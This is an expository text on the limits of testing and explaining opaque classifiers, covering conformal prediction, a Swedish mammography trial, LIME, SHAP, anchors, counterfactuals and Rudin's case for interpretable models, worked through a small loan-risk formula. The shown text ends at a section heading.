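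Calibration means that 23% of applicants with the refused applicant's score of 0.23 default, but it doesn't show that her own risk is 23%. Half the applicants with that score might be self-employed people who default 36% of the time, and the other half employees who default 10% of the time. The score would then be calibrated but too high for all the employees. A classifier that gave every applicant the overall default rate would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling applicants apart.

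Developers can have a classifier abstain when its score falls within a chosen range of uncertainty, leaving those cases to people. Suppose it makes 500 errors on 10,000 test cases, including 300 among the 1,000 cases with the least decisive scores. If it abstains on those 1,000, it makes 200 errors on the other 9,000, and its error rate falls from 5% to about 2.2%. It makes the remaining 200 errors with confidence, so moving the cut-off a little may not catch them. The developers also have to choose the cut-off on separate data, or the improvement will look larger than it is. People still have to decide the 1,000 difficult cases, and they may be no more accurate than the classifier.

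Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. A developer can, for example, require the set to include the right label at least 90% of the time.

1. Train the classifier, keeping back some labelled examples, say 999, that play no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. For each calibration example, take the score the classifier gives to the correct label and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the classifier did badly on that example.
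3. Sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and take the 900th as the cut-off, q. In general, with n examples and a permitted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, subtract the score of every possible label from 1, and put into the set each label for which the result is no greater than q.

Suppose q is 0.85 for a mediocre digit classifier. The set for a new image contains every digit with a score of at least 0.15. A clear 4 with a score of 0.97 gives the set {4}. A crooked one that scores 0.55 as a 4 and 0.42 as a 9 gives {4, 9}. A set for a loan application that contains both "will repay" and "will default" would be a natural signal to pass the file to a loan officer.

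To prove the guarantee, we add the new case to the 999 calibration examples and imagine computing the result of step 2 for all 1,000. If the cases come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, the new case's result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is therefore among the 900 smallest with probability 90%, and whenever it is, it is no greater than q and the correct label is in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. The condition on order is called exchangeability and is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but the sets are then so large that they are of little use.

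The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. For any one calibration set of 999 examples, the share of future cases covered will usually lie between 88% and 92%. Coverage can vary far more between groups of people. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of applicants in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, but for only 45% of the rest. The average is then exactly 90%, so the guarantee still holds. An applicant from the smaller group would see nothing unusual in her own prediction set.

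Developers can fix this for groups they know about by running the procedure separately for each group, with calibration examples from that group. They cannot do the same for an individual, because the rank argument relies on counting comparable cases, and no calibration set contains enough people who match one applicant in every respect. The guarantee therefore doesn't show whether the applicant's own prediction set includes the right label.

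### A randomised trial in breast screening

All these methods compare outputs with recorded labels. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original data or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Testing the classifier alone cannot show how well clinicians decide with it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an early language model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model on its own scored 92%, which would have led someone who saw only that score to expect a much larger benefit.

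The best evidence that testing can justify the use of an opaque classifier comes from MASAI, a trial of AI-supported mammography in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, when it was 8 or higher, marks on the suspicious parts of the image.

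The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This measure is demanding because a missed cancer counts against the method even if every radiologist agreed that the image was clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

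Screening found more cancers with AI support. Sánchez reports figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, a 2025 analysis by Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, in which screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. In the same analysis, radiologists had 44.2% fewer readings to do with AI support. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

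Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to account for all of the rise. Sánchez points out that the trial's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and the effect of AI support on them is unknown.

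If the women benefited from earlier detection, they did so without anyone explaining how the system arrived at its scores. But radiologists still read every examination, and the marks showed them where to look, so they could judge the tissue themselves. MASAI is good evidence for letting an opaque classifier direct experts' attention, but weaker evidence for letting one decide alone.

Other studies come closer to that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a meta-analysis, includes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's standard for being no worse. However, the study compared ways of reading the same women's images and did not assign women to different kinds of care. In diabetic eye disease, a system that worked without a specialist checking its results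 met the targets its developers had agreed with the US drug regulator. In a trial of 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Sánchez.

A much larger breast screening trial has begun in England. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The National Health Service had started recruiting by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

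## The view that each prediction can be explained afterwards

The bank can learn from test results that its classifier is usually right, but not what in a refused applicant's file counted against her. Supporters of post-hoc explanation think the bank can find this out without replacing its classifier. They vary parts of the input, see how the score changes, and report which parts affected it.

*A Model Explanation System* (2016) is an early and blunt statement of this view. It gives up no accuracy for the sake of explanation. Its main example is a classifier that looks for fraud in credit card records. Such classifiers raise false alarms, so an analyst examines each alert before anyone acts on it, and an alert without a reason is hard to follow up. The proposed system would supply a reason, for instance that two purchases were made in person in the USA today, followed by $1,700 spent in another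 country. The analyst can follow this up without knowing how the classifier treats other transactions, and explaining one case is much easier than explaining the whole model.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the best-known version of the argument. They want a method that works on any classifier, using only its inputs and outputs, so that a bank could replace its classifier and keep the same explanation method. They also want explanations in terms that people understand, even if the classifier works on numbers that people can't interpret. Finally, they want an explanation to be locally faithful, which means that it matches the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. A short explanation may do this even though it cannot match a complicated classifier everywhere.

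Ribeiro and colleagues add that explanations can reveal errors that don't show up in test scores. Their example is the classifier that separated Christian from atheist texts by words in the message headers. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages, while a version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the first version got 57.3% right and the second 69.0%. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, compared explanations of a few messages from each classifier, and most picked the one that did better on the web pages. The researchers needed that second test to know which classifier was better, but the people who read the explanations chose without a second set of labelled data.

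Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complex model needs a simpler stand-in, which they call an explanation model. They showed that six existing methods all use a stand-in of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if a feature of the input is present and 0 if it is missing, and each φ is the number the explanation gives to that feature. An explanation of this kind is a feature attribution, and the methods differ in how they choose the numbers.

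### A loan formula small enough to check

It is easier to compare the methods on a classifier that hides nothing. Suppose a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default as

risk = 0.2 + 0.3L + 0.1S + 0.3LS

L is 1 if the applicant has a late payment on record and 0 if not. S is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history and 0 if not. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is 0.6 or more.

| Late payment | Short history | Risk | Decision |
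|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Accept |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Refuse |

The bank refuses one applicant who has both problems. Without the last term of the formula, the late payment would add 0.3 to her risk, as it would to anyone's. The last term adds another 0.3, but only for people with both problems, and arithmetic doesn't determine how much of that amount to attribute to each problem. Statisticians call this combined effect an interaction, and a large classifier may contain a great many of them.

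### LIME

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photograph, this means greying out patches.
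3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using no more than K parts, and report the weights of those parts.

As a formula, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each one, f(z) is the classifier's score and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of that score. The copy's weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω(g) rules out explanations with more than K parts.

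The April 2016 blog post *LIME* shows how to read an explanation. For the sentence "I hate this movie", the altered copies include "I hate movie" and "I movie", and "hate" should receive most of the weight. In another example, a classifier made of 500 decision trees gave a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The explanation gave weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message header. Deleting the two words should therefore reduce the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and it did. Anyone who can run the classifier can check an explanation this way.

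The loan applicant's file has only four possible versions, so no random sampling is necessary. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

0.125 + 0.45L + 0.25S

The late payment gets 0.45 and the short history 0.25. The fit is off by 0.075 in every case, and puts the applicant's own risk at 0.825 instead of 0.9. Now leave out the version that differs most from her file, the one with neither problem. A linear model can match the other three exactly:

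−0.1 + 0.6L + 0.4S

The late payment now gets 0.6 and the short history 0.4. This model gives an applicant with neither problem a risk of −0.1, which is absurd, but that applicant is no longer part of the neighbourhood. LIME's own weighting falls between these two extremes. With σ = 1 and straight-line distance, it gives the late payment about 0.52 and the short history about 0.32.

The loan formula does not determine how large the neighbourhood should be, so whoever runs LIME has to choose the size. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, say there are no systematic guidelines for such settings and propose a procedure that tunes σ automatically.

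Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal this, because the colour is not in any one patch. A classifier may also be so irregular near an input that no linear model fits it. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide what a group of people earn together. When his method is applied to a classifier, the features take the place of the people, and the method divides among them the difference between the input's score and the score of a reference case.

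Imagine that the features arrive one at a time in random order. Before a feature arrives, the classifier uses the reference value in its place. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here p is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set T of features that does not include i. The term v(T) is the score when only the features in T have arrived, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

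The refused applicant is compared with a reference applicant who has neither problem. If the late payment is added first, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5, and the short history then raises it to 0.9. If the short history is added first, it raises the risk by 0.1, and the late payment then raises it by 0.6. The late payment's average contribution is therefore (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45, and the short history's is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25. These add up to the whole difference of 0.7, with the interaction split equally between the two problems.

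If we instead compare her with an applicant who also paid late but has a long credit history, replacing her late payment with his changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0. Her short history gets 0.4, the whole difference between his 0.5 and her 0.9. The late payment was the main reason before and is now not a reason, although the classifier and the applicant are the same. This is reasonable, because her late payment can't explain why the bank rejected her but accepted a neighbour who also pays late.

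In practice, the reference is usually a whole dataset. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a classifier that estimates a 0.21 probability that a penguin is female. Several of the penguin's measurements contribute to this low estimate when the reference is all the penguins in the data, but its body weight is the main reason when the reference is only penguins of the same species.

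An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Most software therefore estimates the values by sampling. To estimate one feature's value for a loan applicant, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a past applicant and an order of the features at random.
2. Build a hybrid file, taking the chosen feature and everything before it in the order from the current applicant, and the rest from the past one.
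3. Build a second hybrid that is the same except that the chosen feature also comes from the past applicant.
4. Subtract the second hybrid's score from the first's.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

Some hybrids will describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. The classifier's scores for them still go into the average.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values with a theorem. They list three properties that an additive attribution should have, and only Shapley values have all three. The first is local accuracy, which means that the numbers add up to the score. The second is missingness, which means that a missing feature gets zero. The third is consistency, which means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its number should not go down. Lundberg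 and Lee called their version SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

They also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces the distance weighting with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where M is the number of features, |z′| is how many of them the copy keeps, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The weight is infinite for the copy that keeps everything and for the one that keeps nothing, so the linear model has to match both exactly. For the loan applicant this gives 0.45 and 0.25 again. The equally weighted fit gave the same two numbers, but only because there are two features. With three or more, the results generally differ.

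The theorem determines the numbers only after someone has chosen a reference and accepted that the explanation should be a sum, and it doesn't show that 0.45 is a better answer than 0.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to assign credit themselves. In one problem, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people explained the score of 2, and their most common answer was closer to SHAP's than to the other methods'. This suggests that SHAP's numbers are plausible, but people could easily misread them. Each symptom gets a Shapley value of +1, which looks as if curing one would lower the score, but curing either would raise it from 2 to 5.

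### Anchors

Neither LIME nor SHAP shows which other cases an explanation applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues encountered this problem with a classifier that judged whether film reviews were favourable. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the phrase "not bad". A reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier also treats "not" as praise in "not good".

Their remedy, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, is to explain a prediction with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that is nearly always enough for the same prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. For the review, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". Formally, a rule A is an anchor for the input x if x satisfies it and

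prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

where z is an altered copy of x drawn at random and τ is a required level of precision, which they set at 0.95. Many rules may pass, so the method looks for the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies.

The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It estimates the precision of each new rule by running the classifier on samples, and draws more samples for the rules that are hardest to rank. It then keeps the ten best rules and adds another condition to each. Because the precision is an estimate, a rule passes only when the samples show with high confidence that its precision is above τ.

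Suppose that 20% of the bank's applicants have a late payment and 30% have a short history, and that the two are unrelated. Fixing only the late payment leads to refusal in 30% of the altered copies, and fixing only the short history leads to refusal in 20%. With both fixed, refusal is certain, so the anchor is "late payment and short history", which covers 6% of applicants. The anchor would leave out an address in the file if the formula did not use it. Anchors also depend on the population. If 96% of applicants had short histories, "late payment" alone would be enough.

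On real lending data, one anchor predicted a bad loan for any applicant whose FICO score, a common American credit score, was 649 or less. Another came from a model that predicted which released prisoners would be rearrested. That anchor's conditions included being male and being black. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that it would be unfair to use this model for bail decisions.

In another test, 26 students used explanations to predict what a classifier would do in new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". In a task about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43.1% of the cases and got all of them right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89.2% and got 68.3% of those right. The anchors evidently helped people recognise when they didn't know. After a second explanation, though, students with anchors got 87.4% of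 their predictions right on this task, and students with LIME got 89.9% right.

Anchors are least useful for borderline cases, where almost any change would alter the prediction. One classifier gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of the twelve facts in his record, so it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases.

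### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about how much each entry counted than about what would have led the bank to accept her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her this. In their example, the bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the bank to publish the classifier or the applicant to understand it.

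To find such a statement, one searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x and has the desired score y′:

minimise over x′: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises changes to the input. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to y′. It resembles training, except that it adjusts the example instead of the weights, and Wachter and colleagues use the same optimisation software for it. That software usually follows the classifier's gradients, so someone with access to the model has to run the search, although the applicant sees none of the model's internals.

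Much depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change in a feature that varies widely count for less. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, favours solutions that change a few features and leave the rest alone, which are easier to explain to someone.

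They show the effect of a poor choice of distance with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to be different for each student to have an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the search gave fractional and negative values for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. After they corrected this, it gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4, when his real one was 2.7. With the recommended distance, the answers became readable. One student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. For two black students, the search raised the exam score and changed their race to white.

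If a counterfactual changes the person's race, that is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only one way to reach the other result.

The loan applicant has two counterfactuals. Without the late payment her risk would be 0.3, and with a longer history it would be 0.5, so either change alone would reverse the refusal. From her Shapley values, she might wrongly conclude that waiting for a longer history would not help, because subtracting the short history's 0.25 from 0.9 leaves 0.65, which is still above the threshold.

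Which counterfactual is more useful depends on her circumstances. If the bank recorded the late payment by mistake, she knows that she would have got the loan without that mistake. If the record is correct, she cannot undo the late payment, but her credit history will get longer. An explanation that mentioned only the late payment would be true but would omit the one thing that will change. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Sokol and colleagues, in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, also let people compare the routes to each alternative as well as the size of the change.

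Counterfactuals describe only the classifier, so they may not predict what happens when someone acts on them. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may also lose her record of steady employment, and the bank's statement holds only if everything else stays the same. The method hardly works for photographs, because the smallest change that alters the label is often barely visible, and a picture that looks identical to the original does not explain the prediction.

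### Heat maps

For images, many methods present their results as a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it matters. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which a class's score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter. Software can compute this for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network. This is much faster than running thousands of altered copies of the image, but it requires access to the network's weights.

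If L and S are treated as continuous, the gradient of the loan formula is 0.3 + 0.3S for the late payment and 0.1 + 0.3L for the short history. For the refused applicant, these are 0.6 and 0.4, the same values that the linear fit gives without the farthest case.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that gradients are hard to interpret when a classifier is very confident. In logistic regression, the gradient for a feature is its weight times s(1 − s), where s is the score. The value of s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the score is 0.5, but about 0.001 when the score is 0.999. A feature can therefore be the whole reason for a confident prediction and still have a gradient close to zero, because a slight change to it would barely change the score.

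DeepLIFT, one of the six methods that Lundberg and Lee unified, avoids this by comparing the image with a reference image and dividing the whole difference in score among the pixels. For a handwritten 8, the resulting map can show which pixels to erase to make the network classify the image as a 3.

### What question each answer addresses

The refused applicant could now receive any of these explanations:

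| Explanation | Answer | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to all four cases | Late payment 0.45, short history 0.25 | How much does each entry change the risk on average, over all versions of the file? |
| Linear fit without the farthest case | Late payment 0.6, short history 0.4 | How much would her risk fall if one entry changed and the other stayed? |
| Shapley values, reference with neither problem | Late payment 0.45, short history 0.25 | What accounts for the gap between her and someone with a clean file? |
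| Shapley values, reference with a late payment | Late payment 0, short history 0.4 | What accounts for the gap between her and someone else who paid late? |
| Anchor | Late payment and short history together | Which entries are enough for a refusal? |
| Counterfactuals | Remove either one | What would have led the bank to accept her? |
| Gradient | Late payment 0.6, short history 0.4 | How fast does the risk change if an entry changes slightly? |

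Every answer is correct, though someone who saw only the middle column might think they contradicted one another. The bank could truthfully tell her that the late payment accounts for most of her extra risk, or that it accounts for none. So an attribution is incomplete without its reference or neighbourhood, and whoever chooses those has a good deal of control over what she hears. A real classifier has no short formula to check the answers against, so they have to be tested by experiment.

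### The husky and the wolf

In the most famous demonstration of the approach, from the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression that took its inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception, a large image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

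The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

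| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow had other theories, but afterwards they were much more certain. The totals imply that at least one student identified the snow and still trusted the classifier.

The study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look. The flaw was also easy to show, because snow fills visible patches of a photograph and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. A classifier that relied on the overall tint of the picture would have been as bad, but greying out patches might not have revealed the problem.

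## The view that consequential decisions need models people can read

The explanations described so far for the refused applicant all come from a second procedure, which leaves the classifier opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the bank should instead replace the classifier with a model people can read. The calculation that led to the refusal would then also be the explanation, so nobody would have to check whether the two agree.

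Her argument is mainly about decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as parole, medical treatment and credit. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts these with low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, for which researchers originally developed most of the methods.

### An explanation that is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, a bank could make its decisions with the explanation and discard the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some applicants. If it agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant may have no way to find out whether she is one of them.

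A model that reproduces another model's outputs may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin thinks this conclusion may be mistaken, because age and criminal record are correlated with race and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model may therefore give race some weight only because it fits the scores poorly.

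This argument works best against explanations that approximate the classifier, which a counterfactual doesn't do. "Without the late payment, your risk would have been 0.3" is exactly true of the loan formula, although it leaves out most of the formula. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is instead that the smallest change by the bank's measure may not be the easiest for the applicant. An applicant might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt than to find a job that pays $500 more a week, or the reverse, and the bank usually doesn't know which.

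She also points to mistakes people make when using a complicated score. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, but some may not know they have to, and they would see the omission in a readable model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. With three entries, the figure would be about 3%.

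### Many models with similar accuracy

Rudin disputes the usual reason for keeping a black box, which is that it is more accurate. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less readable, especially for data in tables whose columns mean something, such as income or number of late payments. She explains that limited data can't single out one best model. She calls the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one the Rashomon set. If this set is large and its members differ a great deal, it probably contains some simple models.

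Her evidence that such sets are often large is that random forests, neural networks and other methods, which work very differently, often score about the same on the same table. She presents the argument as a hypothesis. It gives the bank good reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee that one exists, and the search can be computationally hard.

Two equally accurate readable models may also give the applicant different reasons, or even different decisions. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, since an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense when their test scores are alike. But the applicant would learn only why the chosen model refused her, even though another equally accurate model might have accepted her.

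Rudin also thinks that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses much of the benefit of being able to read them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and then reprocessing it.

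### Rules, points and curves

The simplest readable model is a short list of rules, applied in order. Rudin gives one that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
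4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The prediction for a man of 22 with two prior offences comes from the second rule. The model predicts arrest for a man of 19 with no record because of his age and sex alone. Many people would object to that, and they can do so because they can read the rule.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the possible lists.

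On those data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. This similarity is a strong argument against paying for a secret score with over 130 inputs, but weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. However, she cites other studies in which readable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

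A points-based score is nearly as simple. In another model that Rudin describes, a released prisoner gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, one for a longer record still, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24. Being 40 or older takes one point away. The total gives the risk of another arrest within three years:

| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
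|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a risk of 73.1%. Without the point for age, the risk would be 50%. The table is a logistic regression, with risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 1)). RiskSLIM, the program that produced it, allowed only whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and penalised every nonzero weight, so a person can add up the points without a calculator.

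An additive model can follow more complicated patterns. It gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the results:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The log-odds are the total that logistic regression turns into a probability, so −2.2 means about 10% and 0 means 50%. Each f with one input can be plotted as a graph, and logistic regression is the special case in which all the graphs are straight lines. The model includes terms with two inputs only for selected pairs, and each of these can be plotted as a heat map.

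In one such model of deaths from pneumonia, b is about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient is average and adds nothing, the total is −0.85 and the risk of death is about 30%. The contributions of age and fever resemble Shapley values, but nobody has to estimate them, because the model adds them up directly. Interactions have their own terms, as in the loan formula.

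### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The pneumonia model comes from the best-known case for readable models, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for them because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

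Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher score than one who survived. But the project also tested a rule-learning program, which learned from one of the datasets that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

As London notes, the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that sent them home because of the pattern would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive.

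The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. They used logistic regression instead. It also had a negative weight for asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

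Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They also tried to predict which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. These are the AUCs on held-out patients:

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
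| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat the black boxes on both tasks. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the project's networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. That would make them roughly equal to the additive model.

The asthma pattern was easy to find among the model's 56 graphs, and an expert could delete the graph or redraw it. The researchers also noticed two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

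A held-out test wouldn't have revealed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Correcting the model might lower its test score. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and insisted that a human expert must still be able to understand and edit it before doctors use it.

Readability has limits here too. London's objection to using such a forecast to decide who gets care applies equally to a readable model. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations and would change if someone added or removed an input. Deleting the asthma graph also doesn't reveal how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who don't get intensive care. The researchers recognised the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they could easily have overlooked a misleading pattern that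 seemed medically plausible.

### Long models and short reasons

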